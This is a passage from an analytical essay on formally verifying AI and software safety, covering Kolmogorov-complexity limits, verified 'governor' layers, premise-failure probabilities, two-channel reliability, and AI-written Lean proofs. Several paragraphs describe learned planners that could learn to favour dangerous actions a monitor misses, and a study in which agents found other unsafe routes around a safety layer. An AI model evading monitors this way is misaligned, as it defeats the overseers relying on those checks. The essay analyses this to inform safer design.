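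Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a stronger limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so random data have high complexity. Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it should obey as one string x. He then proves that for large enough n, a sound formal system can never prove the statement

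> x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n

He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a certain complexity.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a formal system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit. That alone makes Hasan's combined statement unprovable under any policy. But a verifier doesn't need to prove anything about complexity. Suppose the policy limits a robot's speed to 1 metre per second, the input is a camera image of random noise, and the output is a speed of 0.5. The string is as complex as the noise, but proving compliance only requires showing that 0.5 is less than 1. The same proof works for every image, so a simple verifier can certify every compliant case.

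Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible, but it would be useless if the cases he has in mind had no proofs.

### A small verified layer above learned parts

Because proofs about large networks are so limited, engineers can keep the final choice out of the network. Fisher told Muehlhauser in an interview that roboticists were increasingly interested in adding a "governor" that assesses each proposed action before the robot takes it. He hoped the deciding agent could use 1,000 rules or even 100, few enough to verify, where a learned system might need 100,000 nodes. In the delivery robot, one network could recognise obstacles and another could propose routes, while a verified agent makes the final choice and never chooses a route it believes to be blocked.

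The agent's belief about whether there is an obstacle comes from a network. If the network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the robot meets 20 a day, the robot will drive at an obstacle about once every 50 days, even though the agent obeys its rules each time. A verifier for networks can help a little by proving that the network reports an obstacle for every image close to a given one. Combined with the proof about the agent, this shows that the robot stops for all of those images, but it doesn't cover any others.

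The network that proposes routes can leave out the good ones, as any planner can. If its training rewards proposals that the agent accepts, it may also learn to favour routes whose dangers the other network can't detect. The agent would approve these, since nothing in its beliefs counts against them.

The sentence classifiers in the competition could serve as a similar layer for a chatbot by screening messages before a larger model answers them. The proof would cover the small classifier but not the language model that turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The numbers for an unusually worded message could fall outside every box the verifier has checked.

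Blocking bad actions one at a time may also achieve less than it seems to. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which a safety layer blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions for customers. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is only one study, and their survey gives most of its main findings the lowest certainty rating. But the weakness is plausible, since guarantees from this kind of monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences. For example, a rule might let the delivery robot put down any parcel that leaves half of the corridor free, but two such parcels side by side could block the fire exit.

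## How much confidence a proof about decisions gives

A robot's safety layer can follow its rule every time and still let two parcels block a fire exit. People deciding whether to rely on a robot therefore need to know both whether its proof is valid and how likely the proof's premises are to be false.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes this into account. Let X be a bad event, and let A mean that the argument against X is sound. Then

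> P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | ¬A)·P(¬A)

A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

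A proof is the extreme case because it makes P(X | A) zero, but even then P(X) can be well above zero. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the rule that someone who is 99% sure an argument is sound can use it to lower a probability by at most a factor of 100. The rule assumes that a flawed argument leaves the probability of X unchanged.

### Adding up the premises

A claim that an agent's action is close to the best available needs four premises: a sound proof, a working machine, an accurate world model and the right criterion. Here are some invented failure probabilities, with the proof and the machine combined:

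| Premise | Probability that it fails |
|---|---|
| The proof is sound and the machine runs the program | 0.001 |
| The agent's world model is accurate enough | 0.1 |
| The criterion is close enough to what people want | 0.2 |

In 1,000 cases, we would expect the proof or machine to fail in 1, the world model in 100 and the criterion in 200. At most 301 cases therefore contain a failure, so the guarantee holds in at least 699, or 69.9%.

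This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If two premises fail in the same case, the sum counts that case twice, which can only make the total too high. The guarantee would cover 71.9% of cases if the failures were independent, and 80% if the other premises failed only in cases where the criterion failed too.

A perfect proof on perfect hardware would raise the minimum by 0.1 percentage points, from 69.9% to 70%. Halving the criterion's failure rate would add 10 points.

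An agent with a wrong estimate may still pick a good action, so not all of the uncovered cases end badly. If a quarter of them did end badly, the probability of a bad result would be at most about 7.5%. But the theorem doesn't establish that fraction, so the developers would need separate evidence for it.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and a proof checker checks only the calculations. These are worth checking because small chances of error add up. One safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake in each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

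However, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the model behind the safety argument. The argument had treated the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions as evidence of safety. But observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so they would find that their own planet had survived even if such disasters were common. Correcting the flaw lowered the estimated risk further, but a proof checker would have accepted the original calculation.

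### Why measured failure rates may be too low

Developers could try to replace the invented figures with measurements from ordinary use. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, points out that testing gives a valid failure rate only if each test case is exactly as likely as it is in real operation. An agent that searches for the best action changes these probabilities.

Suppose the delivery robot's model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of badly overrating any route, independently of the others, and that an overrated route always gets a higher estimate than an accurately rated one. A robot that picks its route at random will take an overrated one on 0.1% of trips. If it compares 100 routes and takes the one with the highest estimate, the figure rises to 9.5%, and with 1,000 routes it rises to 63%. The model is equally accurate in all three cases. The increase comes from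 comparing more routes, which is an example of the optimizer's curse.

The criterion's failure rate has the same problem. The robot whose criterion ignored courtesy seemed to improve until it was driving for four hours a day, so a trial that stopped there would have found nothing wrong.

Developers should measure failures while the agent searches as hard as it will in use, and measure again if a later version searches harder. They should also employ testers to look for errors deliberately. Rushby notes that people who test secure systems by attacking them already aim at the assumptions behind a proof, because these are the most attractive targets.

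### The probability that software is perfect

Engineers who assess nuclear and aircraft software can express the confidence a proof gives them as a probability. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, suggested that they estimate how likely a program is to be *perfect*, meaning that it will never have a critical failure however long it runs. A valid proof that the program meets its specification raises this probability, but not to 1, because the specification may leave out something important.

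Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show why this probability matters for a system that has to work many times. Let p be the probability that a program has no faults, and f the probability that a faulty one fails on any single use. The probability that the program survives n independent uses is

> p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same. If p is 0.99, the program has at least a 99% chance of running a million or even a billion times without failing. A program that fails once in 10,000 uses has practically no chance of running a million times without failing. Rushby says testing can establish failure rates down to about one in 10,000, but cites a calculation that testing for the lower rates required of aircraft could take 114,000 years.

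Adding a second argument with different premises can also reduce doubt. Ord and colleagues describe how physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva, by giving three arguments that would all have to fail for a disaster to happen. The first is that any black hole the collider produced would evaporate at once. The second is that a black hole that didn't evaporate could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which it probably couldn't do. The third is that even if it did lose its charge, the long lives of dense stars limit how fast it could grow.

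Littlewood and Rushby (2012) apply a similar idea to machines in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is simple and hard-wired. Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two such systems to get the chance that both fail, because the same difficult situations tend to make both fail.

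Littlewood and Rushby multiply the complex system's failure rate by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Imperfection is a permanent property of a design, not an event that happens in a particular emergency. If we already know how often the complex system fails, learning that the simple one has a flaw somewhere doesn't change the chance that the complex one will fail this time. They also assume, pessimistically, that a flawed simple system fails whenever the complex one does. The probability that both fail is therefore at most

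> P(complex system fails) × P(simple system is imperfect)

Multiplying probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/100 gives one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add another one in 100,000 for causes that could affect both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement, which brings the total to about two in 100,000. Making the simple system perfect would therefore only halve the total. British assessors often refuse to accept any figure below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, and Littlewood and Rushby interpret this refusal as permanent doubt about such shared causes.

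Assessors are also unsure of the probabilities they multiply. Littlewood and Rushby report the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% sure that one probability is below 1/10,000 and 90% sure that the other is too, they can be 85% sure that the product is below one in 100 million. They can add the doubts without assuming independence, for the same reason that we could add the probabilities that the premises fail.

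An AI system might combine a learned planner with a small, verified module that stops dangerous actions. Multiplying the probability that the planner proposes a dangerous action by the probability that the module fails to stop it is valid only if a flaw in the module doesn't affect what the planner proposes. If the planner searched for actions that the module fails to stop, a flaw would make dangerous proposals more likely, and multiplying would be wrong.

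Rushby also ranks the ways a formal verification can mislead. He considers mistakes in translating requirements, designs and assumptions into formal statements the main danger, followed by gaps in what the verification covers, with errors in the proof software "a distant third". He thinks assessors could justify probabilities of about 1/10,000 for each of the first two and 1/100,000 for the third, so errors in the proof software would account for less than 5% of the total. These are judgements about small, simple programs, based on experience.

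He thinks wrong requirements cause most failures of safety-critical systems, but he leaves them off his list because they would undermine the safety case for the whole system, not just its software. A wrong criterion in an AI is this kind of error, and leaving it out of the invented account above would remove the largest figure.

### Arguments for relying on decision guarantees

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that engineers must verify what a general AI is trying to do in order to establish that it is safe. Engineers can't check its behaviour in every situation, because they can't foresee the situations or the behaviour. The paper's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect that the moves would tend to lead to a win.

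Chess is an unusually favourable example because its rules give the computer an exact world model and define winning. This removes the two main sources of doubt, which are whether the model is accurate and whether the criterion is right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could reply that, however hard it is to get the model and the criterion right, nobody has a way to list a general AI's actions in advance. This is true, but people can also check each action as the AI proposes it, as in the gatekeeper designs. Their argument is strongest where no gatekeeper could tell a good action from a bad one, but in those cases it is also hardest to know whether the criterion is right.

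MIRI went further, claiming that without a proof, an AI "definitely won't work". The best defence of this claim is the earlier example of a program that makes a million unproved rewrites, which together have about a 63% chance of damaging its criterion. Replacing 0.1% with 63% in the account reduces the guarantee's coverage from at least 70% of cases to at least 7%. Proofs of the rewrites could therefore be worth about 63 percentage points, whereas perfecting a program that already has a 99.9% chance of working is worth only 0.1.

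But this still doesn't support "definitely". MIRI also calls proofs a useful complement to testing, which would be odd if every design without a proof were bound to fail. A more modest claim is that designers who can't state what they would need to prove don't understand why their design should work. That is a good reason to try to state the theorem, though designers can also show their understanding in other ways.

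Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also supports focusing on what an AI tries to do, but for a different reason. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. If the AI buys her apples because it believes she likes them, when she would have preferred oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. He separates the problem of building an AI that tries to help from the problem of making it good at helping.

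This separation has a practical advantage. An AI that is trying to help has a reason to find out about the oranges, so it may reduce some errors in its world model and its idea of what people want. But a decision guarantee establishes alignment in Christiano's sense only if the criterion refers to what the person wants, as in the off-switch game. A robot that provably maximises the number of apples it buys has a decision guarantee, but it isn't trying to help anyone. Even a robot that is uncertain about what people want may never discover its mistake if the possibilities it considers don't include the truth, as in Carey's examples.

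### Arguments against relying on them

Some critics of Yudkowsky's proposal would rather rely on testing. They argue that programmers can write programs far more complicated than anyone can verify, that most software only has to be good enough, and that careful developers who stop to write proofs will fall behind careless ones.

Testing has an advantage over proof because a test can expose a false premise about the world. The delivery robot's designers could learn more about glass doors by testing it in the corridor for an afternoon than by proving any theorem about its program. But tests can't establish the very low failure rates needed when a single failure would be catastrophic, and they cover only the situations the testers create. Rushby recommends using both, partly because tests can probe the assumptions behind a proof. The competitive argument was strong when a proof took years of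 expert labour, but it weakens as proofs take less work.

Goertzel's objection concerns the step from an AI's internal processes to their physical effects, which he considered harder than the internal proof. The account supports him, since the physical premises and the criterion contribute 0.3 to the total, compared with 0.001 from the internal part. *What Use is Verified Software?* (Rushby, 2007) raises a similar question in its title and answers that the world cares about systems "that do their jobs well".

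The best reply to Goertzel is that every approach to safety has to make this step, and a proof about decisions at least narrows the search for mistakes. If a robot with such a proof hits somebody, investigators can concentrate on its sensors, world model and criterion instead of searching the whole program.

In *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*, Goertzel proposed an alternative system that would pursue its goal while also trying to keep it simple to estimate, from the available data, how well it will achieve that goal. This could reduce errors in the world model by steering the system away from complicated plans with uncertain results. But a plan can be simple to assess and still be dangerous if the data leave out the danger. For example, a robot that has never encountered a glass door could find its path through a corridor easy to predict and still collide with one.

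### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Proofs have quickly become easier to produce. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Claude could complete many difficult steps but still needed a human "project manager". In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, work that mathematicians had expected to take years.

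The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project. Anthropic reports that they succeeded by using a shared map of which statements depended on which others. The resulting formalization has about 13 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people sometimes suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of code, the statement of the theorem.

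Computer checking could help even more with proofs that few people could check in full. One example is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Scientific American, it runs to some 15,000 pages in hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors.

Much shorter published proofs can contain errors too. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects cases in which published proofs were wrong but the theorems were true. An editor of *Mathematical Reviews* estimated that perhaps half of the proofs in the papers it reviewed were wrong, although most of the results were true. The essay acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal. There is less reason to expect a program to be correct when its proof is wrong, since OSS-Verify found hundreds of bugs in software that developers had already tested.

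A machine-written proof also needs careful checking. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a short, invalid proof that Lean appeared to accept. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. The proof used these two results to derive a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

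The error was not in Lean's small core checker, and Lean's developers fixed the function within days. Listing the bogus proof's axioms would have shown an extra one that relies on the compiler. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and it also passed two independent external checkers.

People have very little to check in the Lean proof of Fermat's theorem. The theorem's statement fits on one line, and software confirmed that it matches the version in Lean's main mathematical library. Claude's agents caught several false intermediate statements before trying to prove them, but the checker would have rejected any proof that relied on one anyway. By contrast, a false premise about a corridor or a brake can appear in a proof as an axiom, and the checker will accept whatever follows from it. Nobody has yet formally defined what it means for an AI to "try to be Friendly".

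As proofs become easier to produce, they also become weaker evidence that a program's designers understand it. Designers who write a proof themselves have to work out why their program behaves as it does. If AI agents write a 13-million-line proof that nobody reads, the designers may know that the theorem is true without knowing why.

In the account above, even proofs that took no effort would add only 0.1 points directly. They could help more with the larger terms. If proofs are easy to produce, engineers can include more possibilities in their model of the environment, which makes the model more likely to cover what actually happens.

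They can also test a specification by trying to prove consequences it ought to have, as Rushby recommends. The delivery robot's designers might try to prove that it never drives over anything lying on the path. The proof would fail for an object two centimetres high, and they would discover the mistake about laptops before the robot crushed one. AI agents could try to prove thousands of such statements. But if the designers' model of the corridor contained only objects more than ten centimetres high, the proof about the robot would succeed and the mistake would remain.
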